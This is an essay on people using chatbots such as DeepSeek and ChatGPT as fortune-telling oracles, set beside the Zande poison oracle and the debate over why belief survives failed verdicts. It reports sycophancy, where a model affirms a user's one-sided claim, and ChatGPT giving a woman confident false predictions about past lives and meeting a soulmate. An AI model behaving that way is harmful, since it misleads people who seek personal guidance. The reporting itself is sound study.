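# Language models used as oracles, and why belief in them survives wrong answers

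## What it means to use a language model as an oracle, and how common it is

Divination is the practice of reading signs, such as lots, cards or charts, to get answers to questions that ordinary means cannot settle. Some people now do this with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and its Chinese rival DeepSeek. In a typical consultation, a user tells the chatbot to answer as a master of Bazi, a Chinese system that reads a person's fate from the year, month, day and hour of birth. The user then enters their own date and time of birth, sex and birthplace, and asks, "Will my ex contact me?" The chatbot returns a personal reading almost at once, usually for free.

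Such questions are common on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network also known as RedNote. In *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments from the site about divination with DeepSeek. Apart from general fortune readings and off-topic chatter, love was the most common subject (3,411 comments), followed by jobs, study and exams (3,195) and paid lucky draws in video games (1,470). In *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) coded 1,045 posts from Xiaohongshu and the microblog Weibo and found a similar order, with romance in 27% of posts and career in 23%. About 3.5% concerned lost property. Neither study can show how common the practice is among chatbot users, because both teams searched specifically for posts about fortune-telling.

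Anthropologists use "divination" broadly. Espírito Santo (2019), in *Divination*, describes it as a way of reaching answers to personal or social problems, which can include diagnosing a present trouble, forecasting an event or even intervening in someone's destiny. An oracle is the device, person or system that people consult and whose answers they treat as authoritative. The most important oracle among the Azande of central Africa was a poison given to chickens. In the consultation about the former partner, the oracle is DeepSeek.

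Oracle-style use means asking a language model to supply the judgement, interpretation or decision on a personal question, instead of asking for help in reaching one's own. A person who types "Should I leave him?" into ChatGPT, with no mention of birth charts or fate, may still be asking for a verdict to go by. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) proposed the idea in *LLMs as Oracles* and set out to measure such use in ordinary chatbot traffic, most of which has nothing to do with the occult.

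Divination and oracle-style use overlap but are not the same. Prock, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretive Cultures*, interviewed tarot users who bring AI into their readings. Three let the AI do all the interpreting and looked at the cards themselves only afterwards, which is a clear case of oracle-style use. Another practised divination without treating the AI as an oracle, asking ChatGPT for three different interpretations of a spread and weighing them personally.

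People give similar reasons for both habits. Li and colleagues' interviewees liked that DeepSeek is free and that they could ask it even silly questions; one said she would never ask a human fortune-teller which celebrity to follow. Some had tried it out of curiosity after seeing the posts, and others turned to it when they were worried about an exam or a relationship. When Cheng and colleagues asked American users why they take personal questions to a chatbot, 81% chose its constant availability, 65% its speed or ease compared with asking a person, and 58% the feeling that it is less judgemental. For *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 habitual users of AI fortune-telling in China. They found that those who wanted entertainment or comfort took to it readily, while those facing a major decision tended to treat the reading as one input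 among several.

### What the model does with the question

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, given everything written so far, then picking one, adding it and repeating. When a user asks for a Bazi reading, it produces the sort of text that tends to follow such a request. It has no access to the former partner's mind, and its only information about the relationship is what the user typed.

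A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same question can get a different answer on a second try. Changing the wording can also change the answer. One Xiaohongshu user, quoted by Li and colleagues, tried several of the prompt templates people were sharing and found that "each one calculates a different result".

The user's message often contains more than the question. Someone who writes "we had such a good thing, will he come back?" shows which answer they hope for, and the model generates its reply from that wording as well as from the earlier conversation. Some chatbots also add material from past chats.

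Training matters as well. Developers first train a model to predict text from a huge body of writing. They then apply preference training, in which people, or models standing in for them, judge which of two answers is better, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the example of a model agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them based on a one-sided account.

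Cheng and colleagues argue that language models are a riskier kind of oracle than the old ones because they are always at hand, give specific and confident answers, and can follow the asker's leanings. Traditional oracles gave ambiguous answers that people had to interpret for themselves, and the asker's leanings do not affect which side of a coin lands up or which card is drawn. The argument is reasonable, but it simplifies the older oracles a bit. The Zande poison oracle answered yes or no, by the death or survival of a chicken, which leaves little room for interpretation. Human diviners also adapt their answers to the asker. Espírito Santo describes how the Kalanga diviners of Botswana fit what they say about a throw of ivory pieces to the client's circumstances. Cheng and colleagues measured how people ask, and they state that they did not measure the harms they fear.

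### Four tasks and eight roles

Their typology first divides uses by what the user wants done. Two tasks concern beliefs (understanding oneself or others, and judging whether something is right or likely) and two concern actions (choosing what to do, and expressing oneself to someone). Each task has an oracle role, in which the model supplies the result, and a non-oracle role, in which it supplies material for the user's own thinking. The examples in the table all concern a former partner who has gone quiet.

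| Task | Oracle role | Example | Non-oracle role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter | "Does his silence mean he is angry?" | Contextualizer | "What are some reasons people go quiet after a breakup?" |
| Judging | Evaluator | "Was I wrong to end it?" | Deliberator | "What would people weigh in deciding whether I ended it fairly?" |
| Choosing an action | Decision-maker | "Should I text him?" | Strategist | "What could I do now, and where might each option lead?" |
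| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer | "Write him a message from me." | Editor | "Here is my message. Make it shorter." |

Cheng and colleagues put predictions in the Evaluator category along with moral judgements, so "Will my ex contact me?" belongs there. They count only explicit requests, which excludes a message that just says "I feel awful about him", even if the writer is hoping for advice. They also exclude fiction, business letters and factual questions.

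The roles describe the user's request, which the model's answer may not match. A model asked "Should I do a PhD?" may reply with facts about doctoral programmes or with questions for the user to think over. An oracular response is an answer that gives the user an interpretation, a decision or a script.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) rates how far the user hands decisions to the AI across a whole conversation. One sign of a moderate level is that the user repeatedly asks what to do and the model names specific actions, typically three or more times. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, count even a single "Should I text him?", so their figures describe a way of asking questions, which is much milder than dependence.

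### How often people ask this way

Cheng and colleagues examined three bodies of messages, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to assign each message one of the eight roles or none.

WildChat is a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT models from April 2023 to May 2024. The researchers took its 1.8 million English conversations, had a language model pick out messages with anything personal or subjective in them, and ended up with 60,376 prompts. Of these, 18% fell under one of the eight roles. That is about 11,000 messages, or roughly six per thousand conversations, so personal questions of this kind were rare in WildChat unless the first filter missed a great many. In ThoughtTrace, a smaller and newer collection of 8,526 prompts that 1,058 people wrote in 2026, the share was 38%.

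People phrased personal questions in much the same way in both datasets. More than 90% of belief-related requests were oracle-style in each. The share was lower for requests about what to do (44% in WildChat and 45% in ThoughtTrace) and for requests for help in expressing oneself (56% and 52%).

The 90% figure is evidence that people ask belief questions directly, but it doesn't establish that they would accept any answer they got. Hardly anyone wondering about a friend's curt message asks for a list of ways to read it. They ask "is she upset?", and they would ask a sibling the same way. Cheng and colleagues built the non-oracle roles as counterparts to the oracle ones, and acknowledge that these may not be common in real use. In a separate experiment by the same team, people also made oracle-style requests to a partner they thought was human, though less often than to one labelled AI.

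The third body of messages is the most informative about change over time. Fifty-two Americans uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories, 140,834 messages in all, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. About 30,600 of these were personal questions under one of the eight roles. To estimate the trend, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which models the log of the odds that a given personal question is oracle-style:

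$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \alpha_i + \beta t_{ij}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that message $j$ from person $i$ is oracle-style, and $t_{ij}$ is the date of the message in years. Each person has their own starting level $\alpha_i$, so the trend $\beta$ reflects change within people, not the arrival of new donors with different habits. The estimate of $e^\beta$ was 1.40 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.63), which means the odds of a message being oracle-style rose by about 40% a year. Someone who began by asking half of their personal questions in oracle style would ask about 58% of them that way a year later.

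Oracle-style requests stayed flat as a share of everything the donors typed (an odds ratio of 1.09 a year, statistically indistinguishable from no change). The two results are compatible because the donors' total messages roughly doubled each year while their oracle-style requests grew about 2.3-fold, so people were asking for many more verdicts but also using chatbots more for everything else. A fall in Ghost-writer requests also held the share down. With the two writing roles excluded, the oracle-style share of all messages rose, with an odds ratio of 1.30 a year. The 1.4 figure can therefore mislead if it is quoted without saying what the share is measured against.

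The sample of 52 people is small and unusual. On the recruitment site Prolific, 932 people started the survey. Of these, 139 met the criteria, which included regular personal use of ChatGPT or Claude and more than 50 past conversations, and 52 of those finished. All 52 were English speakers in the United States who were willing to upload years of private chats. The early data are thin, with only 82 messages from three people in the first three-month period. The chatbots also changed a great deal between 2022 and 2026, so the analysis can't fully separate changes in the users from changes in the chatbots.

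Automatic labelling adds its own errors. Two human experts each labelled 219 messages and agreed with Gemini on 72% and 74% of them. That is respectable for a choice among nine options, and about as often as the experts agreed with each other. The Interpreter label was less reliable. Of 30 messages that Gemini put in that role, one expert agreed on 9 and the other on 14. The overall count of oracle-style requests is less affected, because some of the rest were Evaluator requests, which are also oracle-style. The experts considered 18 and 21 of the 30 to be oracle-style. But Interpreter is also the role that grew fastest among the donors, with its odds rising 1.76-fold a year. Cheng and colleagues suspect that Gemini often chose the label because of a message's topic. If people talked to chatbots more about relationships over the years, this could have inflated the trend. Decision-maker requests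 rose more slowly, at 1.24-fold a year, but their label is more reliable.

Anthropic's figures come from a much larger sample of about 639,000 conversations with its Claude models in March and April 2026, one per user. Roughly 6% were requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. According to ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's full report, spirituality accounted for less than 5% of the guidance conversations, or below 0.3% of all conversations. Tarot and astrology can only be part of that, so open fortune-telling with Claude is rare. But Claude's users are hardly typical of the public, and the Chinese posts suggest that fortune-telling with language models is more popular elsewhere.

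The same report found that 38% of people seeking guidance added new details partway through to redirect the answer, and 15% disputed the analysis outright. It concludes that users treat Claude as "a sounding board" and not as an oracle. This can be consistent with Cheng and colleagues' findings, because a person can demand a verdict and then argue with it. Cheng and colleagues classified how each request was worded, while Anthropic looked at what people did once they had an answer.

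### Whether a wrong answer can ever show

Wrong answers can weaken belief in an oracle only if somebody notices them, and for many of the questions people ask, nothing shows that the answer was wrong. Three kinds of question differ sharply in how easy it is to notice a wrong answer.

**Dated predictions** can be visibly wrong. Users on Xiaohongshu ask DeepSeek whether they will pass a driving test, what score they will get on an exam, or at which minute to buy a draw in a game, and they soon learn the result. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) describes a clear case from the United States. ChatGPT told Micky Small, a Californian screenwriter, that she would meet her soulmate just before sunset on April 27 at a beach near Santa Barbara. She went to the beach, but nobody came to meet her.

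A prediction without a deadline can be proved right but almost never proved wrong. "Your ex will contact you by Friday" can be checked on Saturday, but without "by Friday" the prediction could come true on any day and can't be ruled out until one of the two people dies.

**Advice** has a different problem, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Someone who takes a job on the model's recommendation and is miserable might have been worse off staying where they were. Someone who leaves a relationship and is happier a year later might also have been happier after staying and talking things through. Chance also has a large effect on how things turn out, so even a bad result is weak evidence of bad advice. Companies can't settle the matter from their records either. Anthropic notes that transcripts do not show how people acted on the guidance they received, or whether it changed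 their minds.

Questions about what another person feels fall between predictions and advice. "Is she upset with me?" has an answer, and the user could get it by asking her. If the user instead accepts the model's answer and becomes distant, they may never learn whether it was right, and her reaction to the distance may seem to confirm it.

**Spiritual and moral claims** have no outcome to check. Xiaohongshu users ask DeepSeek about the reincarnation of a dead dog, or how many past lives they have had and what they looked like in each. One prompt that Li and colleagues reproduce asks for physical evidence of those lives on the user's present body, but the evidence comes from the same model as the claim. Answers to moral questions such as "Was I wrong to end it?" can't be tested either. People can give reasons for and against an answer, and some answers are better reasoned than others, but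 no later event will show that the model got it wrong.

The eight roles do not correspond to these three kinds. The evaluator role includes both "will he contact me?" and "was I wrong to end it?", so we cannot use the figures from WildChat and the donated histories to work out what proportion of oracle-style requests get an answer that could be seen to be wrong. A single reading can also mix the kinds. ChatGPT told Small that she was 42,000 years old, that she had known her soulmate in 87 previous lives, and that the two would meet on April 27. The evening at the beach could test only the last of these claims.

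## How the Azande explained the failures of their poison oracle

People can see that an oracle was wrong and still trust it. The fullest study of how they do so is Evans-Pritchard's *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937; Portuguese edition *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande*, 2005). Evans-Pritchard, a British anthropologist, did fieldwork among the Azande of what is now South Sudan between 1926 and 1930. He kept oracle poison at home, let neighbours use it, and arranged his household affairs by its verdicts. He found this as satisfactory as any other way he knew of running them.

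### The question, the poison and the second bird

The poison, which the Azande called *benge*, was a red powder made from a forest creeper. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, a catalogue entry for one of Evans-Pritchard's photographs, describes it as similar to strychnine. Married men with their own households controlled it, and custom barred women from it. The men used it to ask who was making a relative ill, whether a wife had been unfaithful, or whether a man would die if he moved to a new house. Before colonial rule, courts also used it to decide cases of adultery and killing by witchcraft.

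A consultation usually took place at eight or nine in the morning, in the bush at the edge of the gardens. The operator, often a boy of 12 to 16, mixed the powder with water and squeezed the liquid into a young fowl's beak. Another man, the questioner, then addressed the poison inside the bird. He set out the facts as he would before a prince, sometimes for five or ten minutes, and repeatedly told the poison to kill the fowl if the matter was so and to spare it if not. A small bird got two doses and a larger one three or occasionally four. Eventually the operator put the bird on the ground, where it either died or wandered off scratching for food.

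To settle an important question, the men gave poison to two birds in turn and reversed what death and survival meant for the second. For example, when the first bird's death meant that a man was guilty of adultery, the questioner asked the poison to spare the second bird if that answer was true.

| First bird | Second bird | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dies, meaning "guilty" | Lives, meaning "the first answer was true" | Guilty |
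| Lives, meaning "innocent" | Dies, meaning "the first answer was true" | Innocent |
| Dies, meaning "guilty" | Dies, meaning "the first answer was false" | No verdict |
| Lives, meaning "innocent" | Lives, meaning "the first answer was false" | No verdict |

Reversing the question in the second test is a good safeguard against poison that is too strong or too weak. With only one test, the Azande would convict everyone if the poison killed every bird and acquit everyone if it killed none. With the second test, the results contradict each other in both cases, so nobody acts on them. A person can check a chatbot the same way, by asking a question and then its opposite.

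The second test also does something less obvious. Suppose the question has no effect on the birds, and each one dies with probability $p$, independently of the other. Then

$$P(\text{guilty}) = p(1-p), \qquad P(\text{innocent}) = (1-p)p, \qquad P(\text{no verdict}) = 1-2p(1-p)$$

The chances of conviction and acquittal are equal whatever the value of $p$. If a poison kills 80% of birds, a single test would convict 80% of the accused, but the double test would convict 16%, acquit 16% and give no verdict on the other 68%. The mathematician John von Neumann described the same method in 1951 for getting fair results from a biased coin.

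The second test removes the bias of a strong or weak poison, but it can't make random results informative. If half the birds die at random, half of all double tests will still give a clear verdict, which will be right only by luck. The Zande oracle seems to have worked much like this. Evans-Pritchard reports that the two tests contradicted each other about half the time, and in the two sessions he recorded in full, 8 of the 16 birds died. Both figures are close to what coin tosses would give, though sixteen birds are too few to prove anything.

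In practice the test was a little less fair than the formula, because the Azande sometimes gave the second bird fewer doses to save expensive poison. If the first bird has a 50% chance of dying and the second only 30%, the chance of "guilty" is 35% and the chance of "innocent" is 15%. They often skipped the second bird when the answer wouldn't settle a legal dispute. If four birds lived and a fifth died in tests of unrelated questions, they took this random variation as evidence that the poison could tell one case from another, and they accepted all five answers.

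Evans-Pritchard thought the oracle's operator did not cheat, although Europeans who heard about the oracle tended to suspect it. The operator worked in front of people who had a stake in the result, and he seemed as ignorant of what was coming as anyone else. Birds died when he would have wanted them to live. A believer also had nothing to gain from cheating, because the Azande believed that a false verdict about a marriage meant the bride would soon die. The oracle's frequent contradictions are further evidence against cheating, since a competent cheat would have avoided them.

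### Eight explanations for a failed verdict

In one recorded session, the men asked about the safety of a man called Bamina. The first two birds died, which meant that he would die whether he moved to his new house or stayed in the old one. The third bird lived, which meant that he would be safe in a settlement called Ndoruma's. The men then asked for confirmation, and the fourth bird also lived, which contradicted the third result.

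The men offered different explanations for the contradiction, but none concluded that the poison was killing birds at random. One suggested that the oracle was tired, like a chief who has sat hearing cases for hours. Another thought it had seen some serious misfortune short of death and had chosen this way of warning Bamina. The men took the whole set of answers as a bad omen for Bamina rather than a reason to doubt the oracle, and they began to discuss who might be threatening him. One argued that it must be a sorcerer, because a witch leaves a man alone once he moves away.

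Evans-Pritchard called explanations of this kind secondary elaborations. They draw on a system of belief to explain why a particular answer or rite failed, while leaving the system itself untouched. He lists eight that Azande gave for the poison's failures. Two of them, witchcraft and sorcery, differ in a way that isn't clear from the English words. *Witchcraft, disputes, and trials among the Azande (2014–2016)* (Braak, 2024) explains that witchcraft (*mangu*) was an inherited power that harmed people without any rite, spell or medicine, while sorcery worked through harmful medicines.

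| Explanation | When it applied | What it took for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of creeper | Newly gathered poison killed every bird | The right kind answers questions |
| A broken taboo | Poison killed no birds | Abstinence gives the poison its power |
| Witchcraft | Two birds contradicted each other, though the poison worked on other questions | Witches exist and can block an answer |
| Anger of the owners of the forest | New poison failed although the gatherer had kept the taboos | Their anger can spoil the poison |
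| Age | Poison had lain in storage too long | It could answer questions when fresh |
| Anger of ghosts | The gatherer forgot to give his father a share of the new poison | The dead can spoil the poison |
| Sorcery | A verdict went astray | Harmful magic can reach the oracle |
| Repeated use | Poison stopped killing after several sessions | It could answer questions when unused |

People could easily blame a failure on a broken taboo. Anyone who handled the poison had to abstain from sex for five or six days and from elephant meat, fish and two slimy vegetables for three or four, though people disagreed about the number of days. Smoking hashish was also forbidden. Contact with a single impure person ruined a packet permanently, and in Evans-Pritchard's time many people bought their poison from Azande in the Belgian Congo, so it passed through the hands of strangers. When it killed no birds,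 someone on the route could always have broken a rule.

Most of these explanations depend on the same beliefs that made people consult the oracle. Azande used it above all to detect witchcraft. If its verdicts contradicted each other, they concluded that a witch had interfered, which showed them that witches were real and had reason to fear the oracle. Evans-Pritchard remarks that errors therefore confirmed the oracle's accuracy just as valid verdicts did, since only a mystical power could make it err. Sometimes the men broke off a session to ask the poison whether witchcraft was disturbing it. If a bird then died after several had lived, its death could count as a yes.

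Other explanations were that the poison came from the wrong creeper, was too old or had been used too many times. These are ordinary claims about a plant poison and may well be true. Azande put away poison that was too strong for a few months to "cool", which is sensible if a poison weakens in storage. But these explanations account only for the number of birds that die. Azande used them to explain why one packet had lost the ability to answer, and so assumed that a good packet had that ability to begin with. The explanations may even have protected belief in the oracle better because they were partly true, since people could watch the poison weaken with use.

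Azande did not accept every excuse for a failure. Many told Evans-Pritchard that poison does not go stale and that a broken taboo or witchcraft must be to blame. They rarely accepted the anger of the forest's owners as an explanation, and Evans-Pritchard says that a man who offered it was trying to escape responsibility. At the session about Bamina, one man explained an earlier contradiction by saying that the dead man had died of leprosy, so no one should avenge him, but the others rejected this. Azande argued seriously about which explanation was right, but none of the explanations cast doubt on the oracle itself.

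The Azande even had a test that a scientist would recognise as a control. If they suspected a packet of poison, they might wait for a full moon and tell the poison to kill the fowl if the speaker was going to fly up and pierce the moon with his spears that day. If the bird died, the poison was bad. The test could expose a false answer, but it could discredit only that packet, not the oracle itself. A packet that killed half the birds at random would also pass half the time.

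Besides contradicting itself within a session, the oracle sometimes gave a clear verdict that later proved false, as when a man it had declared safe fell ill. Azande could then say that the verdict had been correct when they received it and that a witch had intervened afterwards. They saw the mismatch between prediction and event as plainly as Evans-Pritchard did, and it led them to look for what had gone wrong with that particular poison or undertaking.

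### Why most failures never came to light

The Azande needed these excuses less often than one might expect, because most verdicts were never tested. Following the oracle's advice often prevented the test. A man who was told he would die in a new house built it somewhere else, so he never found out whether he would have died at the first site.

Most of the favourable answers predicted things that were likely anyway. Azande asked whether a prospective wife would die in the next few years, or whether eleusine, a hardy grain, would do well on a certain plot. Young women usually survived and eleusine usually grew. If the answer was bad, the man chose another wife or another plot, so the answer again went untested.

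They also avoided questions that would be settled at a definite time in the near future. Nobody asked the poison oracle whether he would kill an antelope if he went hunting the next day. People kept to customary subjects, such as illness, long journeys and moving house, and Evans-Pritchard didn't think they did this deliberately to protect the oracle. The Xiaohongshu users who ask DeepSeek to predict an exam score run a greater risk of seeing their oracle proved wrong, because they can compare its answer with the actual score.

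Many questions were also more about the forces that might cause an event than about the event itself. If the oracle gave a man a bad forecast for his health, he took this to mean that witchcraft was already threatening him, and he could try to persuade the witch to withdraw it. If he then stayed healthy, that did not refute the forecast. Often people just waited some days and asked again, hoping that the danger had passed.

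The order of events also protected belief in the oracle. When a relative died, Azande made vengeance magic against the unknown witch responsible. They waited until somebody in the neighbourhood died and then asked the oracle whether their magic had killed that person. If they had named the witch first, everyone might have seen him stay healthy.

The Azande interpreted how a bird reacted to the poison as well as whether it lived or died. A bird that sank slowly and then suddenly recovered could mean that the operator was under a bad influence. One that died after a long series of spasms could mean that a witch was trying to sway the answer. The older men were skilled at reading these signs. A man could also act on a favourable first test and put off the second, confirming test for as long as custom allowed. Some men got engaged and began paying the bride's father after only one test, then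 waited months to do the second.

Azande could be sceptical of their oracles. A man who disliked a verdict might well reject it by saying that the poison used that day was bad, but nobody would say that poison oracles were nonsense. Azande also readily believed that a man had cheated with the rubbing-board, a lesser oracle made of wood. They ranked the poison of different princes by reliability, partly on how past verdicts had turned out. Evans-Pritchard argued that this scepticism relied on the same ideas as the belief. Someone who said that witchcraft had spoiled one packet of poison still accepted that witchcraft was real and that other packets worked.

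Lastly, the king's oracle gave the final ruling in legal disputes. *Spiders In and Out of Court*, which compares Zande practice with the spider divination of the Mambila, notes that his oracle was no different in kind from anyone else's. Without a final court, every litigant could have produced birds to support his own side, and oracles would have constantly contradicted each other in public. Powerful people also had little to fear from the oracle's mistakes. *Witchcraft*, an article by Evans-Pritchard, says that nobles were immune from accusations, and rich and powerful commoners largely so. Evans-Pritchard doubted that the oracle could have kept its prestige in a more democratic society.

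### The dispute over what the Azande were doing

Evans-Pritchard concluded that the Azande reasoned excellently within their beliefs but could not reason against them, because they had no other terms to think in. Anthropologists and philosophers have argued over this ever since. If he was right, people who live among many alternatives should find it easier to question any oracle, though they may not if everyone protects beliefs as the Azande did.

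Robin Horton, an anthropologist who worked in Nigeria, took the first view in *African Traditional Thought and Western Science* (1967). He thought that traditional religion and science both try to explain, predict and control events by appealing to things nobody can see directly. He called traditional systems "closed" because their members had no developed awareness of any alternative to their basic theories, and scientific culture "open" because people knew that rival theories were possible. If people in a closed system can't imagine another way to account for illness and death, they have a strong reason to patch up their theory, because giving it up would leave them without an explanation.

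However, knowing of an alternative did little to weaken the Azande's trust in their oracle. They knew the British courts, which ignored oracles and decided adultery cases on testimony and circumstantial evidence. Both accused men and accusing husbands disapproved of these courts for leaving out the only proof the Azande considered reliable. Horton could answer that a foreign court procedure isn't a rival theory of misfortune. But he came to think he had drawn the contrast too sharply, and in 1982 he replaced it with a more qualified one. Evens, in *Witchcraft and self craft* (1996), goes further and argues that Zande practice was open in a limited but profound sense.

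The second difficulty for Horton is that scientists do something similar. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, used Evans-Pritchard's material in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). He pointed out that believers meet objections one at a time and can answer each by drawing on the rest of the system, so no rival idea gathers enough support to take hold. He gave an example from chemistry, an 1887 theory of how salts and acids break up in water. Measurements showed from the start that the theory did not fit strong electrolytes such as table salt, but for more than thirty years chemists kept it and called these results the "anomalies of strong electrolytes".

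Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, made the point more general in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). When a scientist fails to solve a problem within an established theory, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory. They are often right. For about sixty years, Newton's theory gave only half the observed value for one of the slow changes in the moon's orbit. In 1750 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the calculations, so abandoning the theory at the first bad prediction would have been a mistake. Blaming a side assumption can be reasonable, depending on how likely that assumption was to be false in the first place.

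Polanyi and Kuhn are right that protecting a theory isn't peculiar to the Azande, or even irrational. But the chemists measured their anomalies and printed them in textbooks, where they stayed until someone found a better theory. Astronomers likewise recorded a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained. Azande kept a dead bird's wing as proof of a verdict, but according to Evans-Pritchard they explained each failure separately and never generalised from them. He even suggests that the contradictions in their beliefs became obvious only when he set them side by side in a book. The scientists and the Azande made similar excuses, but only the scientists kept a list of the failures, which seems a better way to distinguish them than Horton's.

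Peter Winch, a British philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, rejected the whole comparison in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964). He argued that the oracle's answers were not hypotheses, so Azande should not be faulted for failing to test them. Whether something is a hypothesis depends on how people treat it, and Azande did not gather evidence for the oracle or worry about its contradictions. In Winch's view, a European who pushes their ideas until they contradict each other misunderstands them. He compared Zande magic with Christian prayer, which can help people accept that they don't control what happens to them. *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society* (2006) takes Winch's central idea to be that every technology has limits, and that people need some way to acknowledge them without being paralysed.

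Evens tells a story about his teacher, the anthropologist Max Gluckman, that makes Winch's position more appealing. Gluckman rang to cancel an appointment because his dentures had broken. He asked why this had happened to him just then, and why he would answer "chance" where a Zande would answer "witchcraft". A dentist could have told him why the dentures broke, but not why they broke that morning. If the Azande were mostly asking the second kind of question, better physics would not have answered it.

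Even so, Winch's account doesn't fit the way Azande handled the poison. They tested each new packet, threw out packets that killed every bird or none, and asked about something impossible, piercing the moon, to catch a bad one. They expected a false verdict to get somebody killed. This behavior shows that they thought an answer could be right or wrong and cared which it was. They accepted that a particular packet might give a false answer, but Winch is right that they never doubted the poison oracle as a whole.

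The anthropologist Ze Hong has defended the straightforward reading, partly in joint work with Joseph Henrich. *Divination: A Cognitive Perspective* (Hong, 2025) argues that divination is a way of getting information, usually to make a decision. Horton belonged to the same tradition, and Hong quotes him as saying that most of the responses were unfavourable. Hong thinks part of the resistance is ideological, because if diviners are trying to find out facts, they are mistaken, and many anthropologists don't want to say that about the people they study.

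A method can last because it seems to work. Hong gives the example of bloodletting, which doctors practised for centuries although it mostly did nothing for patients or harmed them. The anthropologist Martin Holbraad has objected that if divination is a technique for gaining information, "it is an astonishingly bad one". He is right that it is a bad one, but this is an objection only if people could easily tell. The Zande oracle was no better than a coin toss, yet it could seem to work. Some of its predictions were likely to come true anyway, people who heeded its warnings never found out whether the warnings were right, and the Azande blamed the remaining failures on witchcraft.

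The Azande kept using the oracle partly for its social uses, not only because they wanted accurate answers. A husband who didn't want his wife to visit her parents could say that the oracle advised against it, and his in-laws could hardly object. Control of the poison gave older men power over younger men, who had to ask them for consultations, and over women, whom the oracle could convict of adultery. A man could sincerely want to know whether a journey was safe and also find it useful that the oracle could forbid his wife to travel. Of the four accounts, Hong and Henrich's best explains the care that Azande took over the procedure, but a fuller explanation must include these other uses.

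### How benge came to an end

Azande stopped using the poison oracle, benge, around the 1990s, according to fieldwork by the anthropologist Ferenc Dávid Markó that is summarised in *Revisiting the Azande* (Lombard, Braak and Hillary, 2024). Azande in South Sudan had fetched the poison from the Congo, and violent conflict there made the journey impossible. The poison had always been hard to get. Evans-Pritchard once set out for the Belgian Congo to watch people gather the creeper it comes from, but had to turn back with malaria and dysentery.

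Azande partly filled the gap with *dabaya*, an oracle that the neighbouring Bongo had developed. It also uses chickens. The operator cuts the bird's throat and reads the answer from where it dies and the position of its body, according to Markó's *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic* (2024). Markó reports that Azande still speak of the lost benge with sorrow.

This history suggests that wrong answers did not end the use of benge. People who had lost faith in oracles would have had little reason to borrow another one or to mourn the first. Markó attributes the end of the practice to a shortage of poison, which came after at least several decades in which the tests on the two birds gave contradictory results about half the time. This explanation does not cover what everybody thought of benge, and some individuals may well have stopped believing, especially as the churches grew.

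It also weakens two of the explanations for the oracle's long life. Evans-Pritchard gave much weight to the king's authority. Gbudwe, the last independent king of the region where he worked, died in a clash with British forces in 1905, and the colonial courts then refused to accept oracles as evidence, but benge remained in use for most of another century. Royal backing may have helped establish the oracle's prestige, but it did not need a king's court to survive. The system Horton called closed was also open to at least one sort of novelty, because Azande accepted a foreign method of consultation while still believing that a dying chicken can reveal who is harming whom.

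The surrounding beliefs also changed. *Mangu*, the inherited witchcraft that people had used to explain away many of benge's contradictions, has disappeared among the South Sudanese Azande. Braak heard of no accusations of it in interviews from 2015 onwards, and compares it to a musical style that has gone out of fashion. People now mostly fear harmful medicines, which they often buy from specialists. When they are ill, many go to a hospital first. A young man in the town of Yambio told Braak that if a hospital could not cure him, witchcraft must be involved. Braak's research assistants also heard that people still used the termite oracle, in which a person pushes two branches into a termite mound and returns the next day to see which the termites have eaten.

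Through all these changes, Azande kept the more general belief that other people can cause misfortune by hidden means and that there are ways to find out who did it. Dabaya could replace benge because it met the same need. Markó argues that this need becomes more public in times of war and upheaval, when accusations multiply and people want an authority to settle them, and that witchcraft becomes a more private matter in calmer times. Chiefs now use bureaucratic measures to control dabaya and extend their power as judges.

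These findings also qualify Evans-Pritchard's account. Markó (2026), in *New oracles among the Azande*, criticises it as timeless because it leaves out how oracles change. Geschiere, in *Rereading Witchcraft, oracles, and magic among the Azande, fifty-five years later*, contrasts its orderly "explanatory system" with the uncertainty and disorder that recent studies of witchcraft describe. Evans-Pritchard's own session notes show some of that disorder. In them, men at the edge of a garden disagree about leprosy, tiredness and sorcery, but they could bring more birds the next time without agreeing on why the oracle had failed.

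## Why a wrong answer lowers trust so little

It can be reasonable to keep trusting an oracle after a wrong answer. The answer counts against the oracle, but part of the blame can fairly go to something else, such as the stale poison or broken taboo that the Azande suspected. People also seldom see an oracle's whole record. Much of what they know comes from stories, and people tell more stories about successes than about failures.

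### Dividing the blame

No prediction follows from a single belief. Even if the oracle knows who is guilty, its verdict will be correct only if the poison was good, the questioner spoke clearly, and so on. Philosophers call these side assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. A false verdict shows that at least one of the beliefs is wrong, but not which one. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed this out about experiments in physics, and in 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all beliefs about the world. Philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine problem.

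*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) approaches the problem through probability. People can divide the blame for a wrong answer among several assumptions, based on how likely each one was to be false beforehand and how well its being false would explain the error.

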